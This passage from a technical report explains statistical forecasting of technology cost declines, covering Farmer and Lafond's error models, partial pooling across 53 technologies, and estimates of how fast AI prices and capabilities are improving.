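The allowance is probably too small because the test for improvement used each technology's complete record, including the years the hindcasts then forecast. A technology that improved for ten years and then became more expensive could fail the test, which would exclude its large forecast errors. The hindcasts leave out nuclear electricity, for example.

The allowance is also the same size for every technology, relative to that technology's volatility. A forecaster who has good reason to expect a break in one technology's trend, such as evidence that it is approaching a physical limit, has to widen the band by judgement.

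### Solar modules in 2030

Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the log cost of solar modules up to 2013, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. The year 2030 is 17 years later, so the expected change in log cost is $-0.10 \times 17 = -1.7$. This multiplies the price by 0.18, reducing it from $0.82 per watt to about $0.15.

The width of the error band starts from

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m} = 17 + \frac{17^2}{33} \approx 25.8$$

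About two-thirds of this comes from future shocks and one-third from uncertainty about the drift. Allowing for a $\theta$ of 0.63 raises the total to 47.4, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is $0.15 \times \sqrt{47.4} \approx 1.03$. The price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013 only if the forecast missed by 1.7 or more, which is 1.65 standard deviations. With 33 changes, the Student t distribution is close to a bell curve, so the probability of a miss that large in that direction is about 5%.

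Without the autocorrelation, the standard deviation would be 0.76 and the probability that solar will fail to get cheaper would be only about 1%. The value of $\theta$, which came from hindcasts on many technologies, makes that probability about four times as high. The 95% range for the 2030 price runs from about 2 cents to $1.13 per watt. Farmer and Lafond note that individual experts' forecasts for solar electricity seem to have narrower ranges, although the experts were forecasting the cost of electricity, not of modules alone.

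The same method can estimate when one technology will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and, like coal, had no long-term trend in its price. Solar would close a threefold gap in $\ln 3 / 0.10$, or about 11 years, so it has an even chance of being cheaper in 2024. If the competitor's price is more volatile, that date stays the same, but a much earlier or later crossing becomes more likely.

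### Wright's law on 51 products

Lafond and colleagues applied the same approach to Wright's law. In their model, the change in log cost each year is proportional to the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. They used 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing because they had no production figures for it, and electric ranges because production had not grown, so they could not estimate how many had been built before the data begin.

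The resulting error law has the same structure as before. With $X_i$ for the growth in log cumulative production in year $i$, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the shocks, the variance without autocorrelation is

$$\text{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}} X_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X_i^2}\right)$$

If production grows at a constant rate, the fraction reduces to $\tau^2/m$ and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law. Wright's law has an advantage only when past growth was uneven, because the learning exponent can be estimated more precisely from data that show how costs responded to both booms and slumps in production.

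Cumulative production rarely grows unevenly enough to distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of time. Each year adds only a small amount to everything produced before, so fluctuations in annual output mostly disappear in the total. For styrene, a raw material for plastics, yearly growth in output had a standard deviation of 0.089, while yearly growth in cumulative production had a standard deviation of only 0.008.

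In the hindcasts, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, for which there were few forecasts. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction. An earlier test by Alberth had found Wright's law much more accurate, but Lafond and colleagues' results agree better with those of Nagy and colleagues.

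Wright's law would probably lose some of even this slight advantage in practice, because Lafond and colleagues assumed that the forecaster knew future production exactly. A real forecaster would have to predict it, which would add another source of error. When production is likely to keep growing as it has, they recommend Moore's law because it is simpler and almost as accurate. Wright's law is more useful for policy questions, such as what would happen to prices if a government subsidised more solar panels, but only if production causes costs to fall. Falling costs could also cause production to rise, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

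Learning exponents are also harder to compare than progress rates. The estimate for American milk implies that its cost falls by 83% with every doubling of cumulative production, compared with 23% for solar modules. But milk production grows so slowly that cumulative production takes about a century to double, and the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much milk farmers produced before the data begin.

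For solar, the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law makes almost no difference. Using 41 years of data and assuming that cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate, Lafond and colleagues estimate that log price falls by 0.1209 a year under Wright's law and 0.1213 under Moore's. The error band is slightly narrower with Wright's law. They use a single autocorrelation parameter of 0.19 for all technologies, the average of the individual estimates. Choosing a value to match the forecast errors, as Farmer and Lafond did, would have given about 0.4, although the best match varied with the length of the window and the forecast horizon. Lafond and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is missing something.

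### Which numbers come from other technologies

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast takes only one number, $\theta$, from other technologies, although the evidence that errors follow the predicted distribution also comes from those technologies. Lafond and colleagues divide the data in the same way, but give each technology its own learning exponent instead of its own drift.

Pooling the progress rate as well would change the solar forecast modestly. Moving solar's rate from 0.10 to 0.085, halfway to the database median of 0.07, while keeping the same error band would raise the chance that modules are no cheaper in 2030 from 5% to about 8%. Solar's long record is a reason to move its rate less than halfway.

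Other technologies' rates could matter much more for DNA sequencing, which has a short and volatile record. Extending its own progress rate of 0.84 for ten years gives a central forecast of a 4,400-fold fall in cost. With the same $\theta$ as for solar, the 95% range runs from a more than twofold rise to a nearly 50-million-fold fall. That range assumes a bell curve, which is too narrow for so short a record. Uncertainty about the drift accounts for a little less than half of the variance, and data on other technologies might reduce that part.

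## How does a model that partly pools the rates work?

DNA sequencing has a measured progress rate of 0.84 with a standard error of about 0.24, so its true rate could be much lower. How likely that is depends on how common such fast technologies are. The normal hierarchical model, the textbook form of partial pooling, combines both considerations in one formula.

### The weight on a technology's own record

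The model treats technology $j$'s measured rate $\hat r_j$ as its true rate $r_j$ plus a sampling error $e_j$, and treats the true rates as draws from a single bell curve:

$$\hat r_j = r_j + e_j, \qquad e_j \sim N(0, s_j^2), \qquad r_j \sim N(R, B^2)$$

Here $s_j$ is the standard error of the measured rate, $R$ is the group's average true rate, and $B$ is the between-technology spread.

Measured rates vary more than true rates do, because sampling error adds to the real differences. Among technologies with the same standard error $s$, measured rates have a variance of $B^2 + s^2$, of which only $B^2$ is real. That share is the weight $\lambda$ on a technology's own rate, and the group average gets the rest:

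$$\text{pooled rate}_j = \lambda_j\,\hat r_j + (1-\lambda_j)\,R, \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + s_j^2}$$

Statisticians call this estimate the posterior mean. It has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate if the model is correct.

The weight is zero when the spread is zero (complete pooling) and approaches one as the spread grows (no pooling). When the standard error equals the spread, the estimate is halfway between the technology's own rate and the pooled rate. The invented example for AI assumed they were equal, so the rate moved from 1.10 to 0.60.

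The table applies the formula to some of Farmer and Lafond's technologies. It sets $R$ at 0.11 and $B$ at 0.15, the average and standard deviation of their 53 measured rates.

| Technology | Measured rate | Standard error | Weight on own rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
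| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Polyvinyl chloride | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Most of the rates barely change, but DNA sequencing drops from first place to fourth. Its expected improvement over ten years falls from 4,400-fold to about 24-fold.

Pooling also makes the rate less uncertain, reducing its variance from $s_j^2$ to $\lambda_j s_j^2$. For DNA sequencing, the standard error falls from 0.24 to 0.13. The error band around the forecast narrows much less, because other technologies' rates cannot reduce the effect of future shocks. Pooling mainly moves the central forecast. For DNA sequencing, the ten-year forecast of log cost moves by 5.2, while the standard deviation of its error falls from 3.6 to 2.9, ignoring autocorrelation.

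### Where the average and the spread come from

A forecaster doesn't know $R$ or $B$ and has to estimate them from the same measured rates. Empirical Bayes finds the average and spread that best explain all the measured rates together, then puts those values into the formula as if they were certain.

Subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the variance of the measured rates gives a rough estimate of the spread. The 53 measured rates have a variance of about 0.023. Sampling error accounts for about 0.002 of that, and more than half of this 0.002 comes from DNA sequencing. The square root of the remaining 0.021 gives a spread of about 0.145, close to the 0.15 in the table. The method also gives less weight to imprecise rates when it computes the average, which lowers the average from 0.11 to about 0.10.

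A fully Bayesian model also puts a prior distribution on $R$ and on $B$, and averages the pooled rates over the plausible values of both. This gives more realistic error bands, because empirical Bayes ignores the uncertainty in its estimates of $R$ and $B$. The difference is greatest in small groups. With five technologies, the measured rates can be so similar by chance that the estimated spread is zero, and empirical Bayes would then pool them completely. The fully Bayesian model still gives some probability to larger spreads, although with so few technologies the choice of prior could largely determine the result.

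With 53 technologies, the two approaches should give similar results if the bell curve is right. The spread would then be uncertain by about a tenth, which puts DNA sequencing's pooled rate between 0.29 and 0.35. The choice of group matters far more. Leaving DNA sequencing out of the estimates of the average and the spread lowers the spread to 0.12 and DNA sequencing's pooled rate to about 0.25. Using only the 48 slow technologies as the group gives a spread of 0.03 and a pooled rate of about 0.08, which is lower than solar's.

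A prior on the spread cannot determine which of these groups is appropriate or fix the bell curve's poor fit. The five fast technologies inflate the single spread that the model applies to all technologies. As a result, the model shrinks the slow technologies' rates less than their similarity to one another would justify, and it may shrink a rate far above the rest too much.

### What James and Stein proved

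In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that using each measured value as it stands is not the best way to estimate three or more quantities at once. He and Willard James published an explicit improvement in 1961. Their estimator has a version that shrinks towards the group average, which Efron and Morris used for the batters. For $k$ technologies with the same known standard error $s$ and an average measured rate $\bar r$, it is

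$$\hat r_j^{\,\text{JS}} = \bar r + \left(1 - \frac{(k-3)\,s^2}{\sum_i (\hat r_i - \bar r)^2}\right)(\hat r_j - \bar r)$$

The bracketed term acts as $\lambda$ and is estimated from the data. When the measured rates are close together relative to their standard error, the fraction is large and the estimates move far towards the average.

With at least four technologies and normally distributed errors, this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the measured rates, whatever the true rates are. The theorem doesn't require the true rates to come from a common population, so it holds even for unrelated quantities, but the gain is tiny when the true values are far apart. The guarantee applies to this formula with equal standard errors, and it may not hold for technologies whose records differ as much as those of milk and DNA sequencing.

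The result concerns the total, and some members of the group can do worse. Suppose a technology's true rate is a distance $d$ from the group average. Its measured rate has an expected squared error of $s^2$. Treating the average and the weight as fixed, the pooled rate has an expected squared error of

$$\lambda^2 s^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 d^2$$

The term on the left is the reduced sampling error, and the one on the right is the bias from moving the estimate towards the average. Substituting the formula for $\lambda$ shows that pooling helps this technology only if

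$$d^2 < 2B^2 + s^2$$

For DNA sequencing, the limit is a distance of 0.32, so pooling reduces its expected error if the true rate is below 0.43. If the true rate really is 0.84, pooling raises the typical error from 0.24 to 0.53. Even when true rates follow a bell curve, some technologies lie beyond the limit. When standard errors are small, the limit is about 1.4 times the spread, and 16% of the group lies beyond it. Pooling adds little to their error, though, because it hardly changes precise rates.

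This is the Clemente problem in algebraic form. It does not by itself justify exempting the fastest technology from pooling, because a forecaster sees only the measured rate. If the model is correct, technologies with a measured rate of 0.84 and a standard error of 0.24 have an average true rate of 0.32. Some have much higher true rates, but the model cannot identify them in advance.

For a forecaster who cares only about AI, the case for pooling depends on exchangeability, the assumption that AI is a plausible draw from the same group as the other technologies. James and Stein's theorem is not enough, because the total error across milk, polyethylene, transistors and AI can fall while AI's own forecast gets worse. If AI is a plausible draw from the group, the pooled rate is the better estimate for AI itself. But if independent evidence suggests that AI belongs to a faster group, the formula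 should use that group's average and spread.

### Rates or their logarithms

The model can pool the progress rates themselves or their logarithms. An increase from 0.05 to 0.10 is much smaller than one from 0.40 to 0.80 on the ordinary scale, but the two are equal on the logarithmic scale because both are doublings. The progress rate already measures a change in log cost, so pooling the logarithms means taking the logarithm of a rate of change in a logarithm.

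The standard error of a logged rate is approximately the ordinary standard error divided by the rate, or 0.29 for DNA sequencing. As an illustration, suppose that the logged true rates centre on the median of 0.07 and have a spread of 0.8, which puts about two-thirds of technologies between 0.03 and 0.16. The weight on DNA sequencing's own rate is then

$$\lambda = \frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.29^2} \approx 0.89$$

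Its pooled rate is 0.63, compared with 0.32 on the ordinary scale. This difference raises the expected ten-year improvement from 24-fold to more than 500-fold, even though the data are the same.

Logarithms suit technologies that are improving because they shorten the long upper tail of the rates. Volatility also rises almost in proportion to the rate, so on the ordinary scale the fastest technologies have the largest standard errors, and their estimates shrink most toward the average for that reason alone. On the logarithmic scale, the standard error depends mainly on the length of the record. Logarithms also give the same result whether the forecaster records progress as a rate or as a doubling time. One is a constant divided by the other, so their logarithms differ only in sign and an added constant. Averaging ordinary rates and averaging ordinary doubling times would give different answers.

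The main drawback of using logged rates is that zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. The model would have to exclude crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose measured rates are −0.01 and −0.13, and would then treat long-run stagnation or reversal as impossible. Slow technologies are also a problem. US corn has a rate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03, so its logged rate is almost meaningless.

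One compromise is to assume that the logarithms of the true rates follow a bell curve, while leaving the sampling error on the ordinary scale. The true rates are then always positive, and only sampling error can make a measured rate negative. This version has no simple formula for the weight, so a forecaster has to compute the estimates numerically. It would suit crude oil better than nuclear electricity, whose measured rate is more than two standard errors below zero. A forecaster who has to allow for lasting reversals therefore needs either to model the true rates on the ordinary scale or to add a separate probability that the technology stops improving.

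### Sampling error in short, autocorrelated records

The standard errors so far assume independent yearly changes. The carry-over of shocks that Farmer and Lafond found makes each additional year less informative, which matters because many of their series have only 15 or 20 points. With their autocorrelation parameter $\theta$, volatility $K$ and $m$ yearly changes, the squared standard error becomes

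$$s^2 = \frac{K^2}{m}\left[1 + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\right]$$

For DNA sequencing, with 12 changes and $\theta$ at 0.63, the bracket is 1.83. That raises the standard error from 0.24 to 0.32 and cuts the weight on sequencing's own rate from 0.28 to 0.18. On the ordinary scale, the pooled rate for sequencing falls from 0.32 to 0.24, so the expected ten-year improvement drops from 24-fold to 11-fold. With $\theta$ at 0.25, the average of the individual estimates, the pooled rate would be 0.27.

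How much of this correction belongs in the sampling error is debatable. If the value of 0.63 partly reflects true rates that change over time, the measured rate could estimate past progress fairly precisely and still predict future progress poorly. Giving it less weight would be sensible for forecasting, but a model that let each technology's rate change over time would describe the problem better.

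Each technology's volatility is also uncertain, by about a fifth in either direction when estimated from twelve yearly changes, and positive autocorrelation makes a short record look slightly smoother than the technology really is. A technology whose record is smooth by chance therefore gets too much weight. Pooling the volatilities as well as the rates would reduce this problem, for example by using the link between speed and volatility to adjust each technology's estimated volatility.

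### A test on speedruns and AI benchmarks

The two closest working precedents pool something other than progress rates. Neither combines AI's yearly progress rate with the rates in a performance-curve database.

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) pooled estimates of how improvements shrink as records accumulate. Speedrunning, the hobby of finishing a video game as fast as possible, has much longer sequences of records than AI does. The paper's dataset had 1,731 world records in 25 categories.

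With $R_{c,n}$ for the $n$th record time in category $c$, their model is

$$\ln\ln\left(\frac{R_{c,n}}{R_{c,n+1}}\right) = \alpha_c + \beta_c \ln n + \varepsilon_{c,n}$$

The left side of the equation measures the size of the next improvement. The coefficient $\alpha_c$ sets its initial size, and $\beta_c$ is usually negative, so later improvements are smaller. Each category has its own coefficients, drawn from bell curves that all the categories share, as in the hierarchical model for technologies. Statisticians call this a random-effects model.

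Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the early records in every category and used it to predict all the later improvements. They compared its predictions with those from separate fits for each category, which could use every record up to the one being predicted.

| Early records used | Error with pooling | Error with separate fits | Error if predicting no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.285% | 3.538% | 3.546% |
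| 5 | 3.163% | 3.173% | 3.314% |
| 10 | 3.203% | 3.221% | 3.332% |
| 20 | 1.224% | 1.225% | 1.346% |
| 30 | 1.272% | 1.252% | 1.357% |

With three records, separate fits were hardly better than predicting no improvement, while pooling reduced the error by about 7%. Pooling's advantage shrank quickly as the number of records grew, and with 30 records the separate fits were slightly more accurate. The weight formula suggests this pattern, since the group adds little information when a technology already has many records. All the errors are similar in absolute terms because most of the measured error comes from a few large improvements that no method predicted well.

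Erdil and Sevilla then applied a similar model to AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. They used data up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. Because an error rate cannot fall below zero, they converted error rates to log odds. They predicted the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. The model pooled $\beta$ completely, using one value for all benchmarks, and partially pooled $\alpha$, the only coefficient that varied between them. Giving each benchmark its own $\beta$ had not improved the predictions.

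The average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for predicting no improvement. This is a weak test because every case in the data was an improvement, so a prediction of zero was bound to be too low. The pooled model was not compared with separate fits, which would have been difficult with an average of about four improvements per benchmark. The benchmark results therefore do not show that pooling helped, although the speedrunning results suggest it would with so few records.

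The model also falls short of forecasting AI's progress rate. It counts records instead of years, so predicting progress by a given date requires a second model for the time between records. It shares information only among AI benchmarks. Its 95% interval for the size of a single improvement was also wide, spanning a factor of about 54.

### Adoption curves from 120 technologies

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, uses many technologies to forecast how widely one will spread. Its fourth chapter is a version of the paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues on the 120 mature technologies. In its model, adoption $Y$ grows at a yearly rate of

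$$k\left[1 - \left(\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

Growth starts close to $k$ and falls to zero as adoption approaches the saturation level $L$. The shape parameter $\beta$ determines how early the slowdown begins.

Wagenvoort gives every technology the same $\beta$ of 2/3 and the same autocorrelation parameter of 0.8. The separate estimates of $\beta$ varied about as much as noise alone would produce, so using a common value lost little. The other parameters are specific to each technology, but one rule sets their prior distributions for all 120 technologies. The method fits each series separately, without estimating the population's average and spread in a joint model. It resembles the hierarchical model, with complete pooling for the shape of the curve and shared priors for the rest.

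A technology's own data largely determine its growth rate, because the prior on that rate is nearly flat over most of the range of the fitted rates. The prior has an average of 1, while the fitted rates average about 0.29. The prior on the saturation level matters more, because early data contain little information about where growth will stop. This prior peaks at 36 times current adoption, whatever stage the technology has reached.

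In the backtests, Wagenvoort forecast each technology's later adoption at the points where it had reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its eventual level. For early forecasts, the errors in the thesis are somewhat larger than the factor of two that Wagenvoort and colleagues report. Forecasts made at 5% missed by a median factor of 1.5 when adoption reached 10%, and by a median factor of 2.4 to 2.8 at the later stages reported.

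The forecast ranges were also too narrow, mainly because adoption exceeded the upper bound too often. Wagenvoort corrected this by stretching the ranges after the fit, multiplying the logarithmic distance from the median by a factor of $w$ above the median and $\sqrt{w}$ below it.

| Adoption when forecasting | Typical miss, averaged over later stages | Exponent $w$ | An upper bound of 3 times the median becomes |
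|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Factor of 2.5 | 1.93 | 8 times |
| 10% | Factor of 2.1 | 2.72 | 20 times |
| 25% | Factor of 1.8 | 3.58 | 51 times |
| 50% | Factor of 1.4 | 1.73 | 7 times |

These are large corrections for a method that already drew on 120 technologies. Data simulated from the model needed almost no widening, with an exponent of about 1.1 at 5% adoption, so most of the problem is that real technologies don't follow the model exactly. The exponents barely changed when Wagenvoort left out one technology at a time and tested the correction on it. This is good evidence for the correction within this sample, although the shared parameters came from the full records of the same technologies.

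The backtests also show how a shared prior can make forecasts worse. Forecasts of the final level were more accurate from 5% adoption than from 10% or 25%, even though the later forecasts had more data. Wagenvoort suspects that the prior on the saturation level is the cause. At 25% adoption, the true level is only four times current adoption, while the prior peaks at 36 times. A prior that took the stage of adoption into account reduced these errors.

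The growth-rate estimates had a different bias. At 5% adoption, they were typically about three-quarters of those from the full record. The prior on growth is so wide that shrinkage is an unlikely cause, and Wagenvoort suggests the cause is how the model treats noise in early data.

The eventual level of solar power is hard to estimate from early data. Its growth is still close to exponential, so current adoption could be anywhere from 0.3% to 14% of that level. The thesis forecasts about 80 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. In the working paper of August 2026, Wagenvoort and colleagues give a median of about 85 and a range of 18 to 290. The top of the range fell by more than a third between these two versions of the same method, while the median hardly changed.

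Wagenvoort writes that the method could be applied to any technology, "such as different methods of AI", but leaves this for future work. Such a forecast would predict how widely an AI method spreads, which can change at a very different pace from its capabilities.

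## How fast is AI improving, in units that can be compared?

Pooling AI with other technologies requires a measured progress rate for AI, and the published figures range from a price that rises slightly each year to one that falls 900-fold each year. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. The cost databases record the price of a fixed function, such as a watt of solar capacity, so the comparable figure for AI is the price of a task of fixed difficulty. Other well-known AI series track different quantities, such as the best model's score or the computation used to train it.

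### The price of a token

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collects 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average price per token rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms. Measured this way, AI has a progress rate of −0.07 and would not pass Farmer and Lafond's test for improvement. Tracking each model's own price over time instead gives a progress rate of 0.07, the same as for polyvinyl chloride.

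Neither figure takes account of quality. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a more capable one at a similar price. Zhu therefore uses a hedonic regression, a standard way of adjusting prices for quality:

$$\ln p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

Here $p_{et}$ is the price of listing $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is the model's capability, $\beta$ is how much the log price rises with capability, and $\delta_t$ is a separate effect for each month. Capability comes from 4,605 benchmark scores. Changes in $\delta_t$ measure how the log price changes at constant capability. At the going price of capability, improvements in the models on sale would have raised their average log price by 0.58 a year. It actually rose by 0.07 a year, so the quality-adjusted log price fell by 0.51 a year, which is a price drop of about 40% a year.

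The 95% interval for that rate is 0.11 to 0.89. The estimate also depends on how Zhu handles errors in the capability scores. Pulling each uncertain score towards the average for models from the same month, using the same weight formula as partial pooling, gives a rate of 0.75. Using the scores unadjusted gives 0.89.

Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test behave differently for models released in different years, possibly because test questions leaked into the training data. Dropping those six leaves the ranking of models almost unchanged (correlation 0.998) but cuts the rate from 0.89 to 0.38. The regression uses the distances between models as well as their order, and the distances are much less certain.

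The decline was also uneven. The index fell by 0.81 between January and December 2025, then rose by 0.05 over the first seven months of 2026. Half of the net fall came in two months, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, weighting by usage raised the measured rate from 1.94 to 3.07. That sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, but it suggests that 0.51 may be too low for the models people actually use.

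### The price of a task

The price per token can fall without the price per answer falling, because reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can use many more tokens per question. Zhu multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model needs for a fixed set of tasks, and could not establish that the price per task had fallen. This is weak evidence against a decline, because the token counts come from one measurement in July or August 2026 and the data include only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in another research group's dataset.

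In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had better data on tasks. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main sample leaves out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

On GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science exam, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), a progress rate of 1.67. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell 11.7-fold a year, a rate of 2.46. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the results as a five- to tenfold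 fall in cost each year. With all models included, the three progress rates drop to 1.33, 1.94 and 0.47.

The research institute Epoch AI has published an estimate of faster progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of 13 each year, a progress rate of 2.6. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), dates this trend from 2023. Roodman and Bye add that coarser evidence points to a similar pace since late 2021.

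The rate depends heavily on how new the capability is. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it is falling 75-fold a year, but two years later it is falling only 4.7-fold a year, a drop in progress rate from 4.3 to 1.5. For example, the cost of an answer from a model scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

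Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes another caveat in Epoch's report, that developers may optimise models for popular benchmarks. A cheap model optimised this way may match an older model's score without being able to replace it in other work, which would make the measured rate too high.

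Roodman and Bye calculate that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. Dividing AI's progress rate of 2.6 by these ratios gives rates of about 0.64, 0.43 and 0.14 for the three technologies, which are plausible compared with the rates in the cost databases. But the ratios compare different periods. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch tracked AI directly only from 2023, while the other series cover decades and the computing series ends in 2001. DNA sequencing's rate over its best three years would be closer to AI's than its long-run average is.

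An older estimate from Epoch AI is higher still. According to Epoch's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly falls ranged from ninefold to 900-fold depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of about 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens that newer models use. Their data also started a year later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and included almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

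### Margins, chips and algorithms

Prices depend on profit margins as well as technology. Suppose a company charges four times what a service costs to run, until competition forces the price down to cost. That one-off cut adds 0.14 a year to a progress rate measured over ten years, but 0.92 a year to one measured over 18 months. Margins can therefore distort AI's measured rate much more than that of solar modules, which have a 34-year record. Margins can also make progress look slower, if companies that have been selling below cost raise their prices at the end of a record.

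Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of profit margins by looking only at open-weight models, which face stronger competition because any company can run them. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science exam and 4.7-fold in mathematics. After dividing by 1.43 to allow for cheaper chips, they were left with a roughly threefold fall a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

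The correction for chips looks slightly too large. The title of the cited source gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which cuts the cost of a given computation by only 23%. Correcting for this would mean dividing by 1.30, which would leave a fall of about 3.6-fold.

AI chips have their own cost series, like the transistors in the databases. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation as the P100, launched in 2016, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, making it 37 times as cost-effective. Over about nine years, that is a progress rate of 0.40, a little below the 0.50 for transistors. AI hardware is therefore improving at a normal pace for electronics, and AI's much faster price declines must come mainly from better algorithms and, to some extent, lower margins.

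A forecaster comparing AI with the technologies in the databases should use AI prices that still include the effects of cheaper chips and profit margins. The price of a solar module also reflects cheaper machinery and the manufacturer's profit, and nobody removed these before calculating solar's rate of 0.10. The threefold figure helps explain why AI became cheaper, but it accounts for only part of the price decline.

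### Training compute for a fixed result

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. As algorithms improve, a developer needs less of it to reach the same capability. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho put this reduction at about threefold a year for language models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it again using a capability scale that combines 38 benchmarks. Their model is

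$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is its training compute, $k$ is the gain from using more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with $\ln F$ lower by $\Delta b / k$. This quotient is a progress rate. With $\Delta b$ at 0.297 and $k$ at 0.168, it is 1.77, a roughly sixfold reduction each year.

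The estimate of $k$ comes from only twelve models, in three generations of Meta's Llama family. Ho and colleagues chose these because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The older two generations imply reductions of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while the newest implies 20-fold. When statistical error is also included, the range is from onefold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

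The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gives a higher estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, for catch-up progress. This is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a leading model has already reached. As with progress measured from a newly reached benchmark score, the starting point is the first success, which takes a lot of compute, so the measured rate tends to be high.

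Compute is easier to put on a common scale than a test score, because halving it means the same thing at any level. But it measures only one input, like the electricity needed to make a tonne of aluminium. To turn it into a cost, the forecaster has to add the progress rate of chips. With a chip rate of 0.26 to 0.40, the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall at a rate of 2.0 to 2.2. A forecaster could in principle pool that rate, but the uncertainty about $k$ makes it much less useful than a direct price. The rate also describes a one-off development cost, whereas the databases mostly record the price of each unit sold.

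### An index without a zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale, using the same statistical framework as Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI figures updated in November 2026, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The trend for non-reasoning models was six points a year.

These points do not convert into a progress rate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. At 14 points a year, the best score a year earlier would be 152, so the logarithm of the index would have risen by 0.09. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave an equally valid index, since the underlying model depends only on differences between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. But the scores would then rise from 52 to 66, and their logarithm by 0.24. Treating the scores themselves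 as logarithms does not help either, because the size of a point is also arbitrary. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, the best models improve by only 0.55 a year.

The index can still show whether progress is speeding up, because the ratio of two slopes does not depend on the index's zero point or unit. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models' scores rose by 0.352 a year before April 2024 and 0.689 a year afterwards, almost twice as fast. The databases cannot provide a comparable figure for technologies such as polyethylene.

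A high index score also does not correspond to a particular function that a buyer could price. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then led the index, and none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Task length is not a cost

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This time horizon has a natural zero, so its doubling time converts directly into a yearly rate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the horizon doubles every 196 days in the data since 2019 (a yearly rate of 1.3), every 131 days since 2023 (1.9) and every 89 days since 2024 (2.8).

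But a longer horizon does not make a given task cheaper. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not increased as horizons have grown. If that share is constant, a model costs about eight times as much to run on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task.

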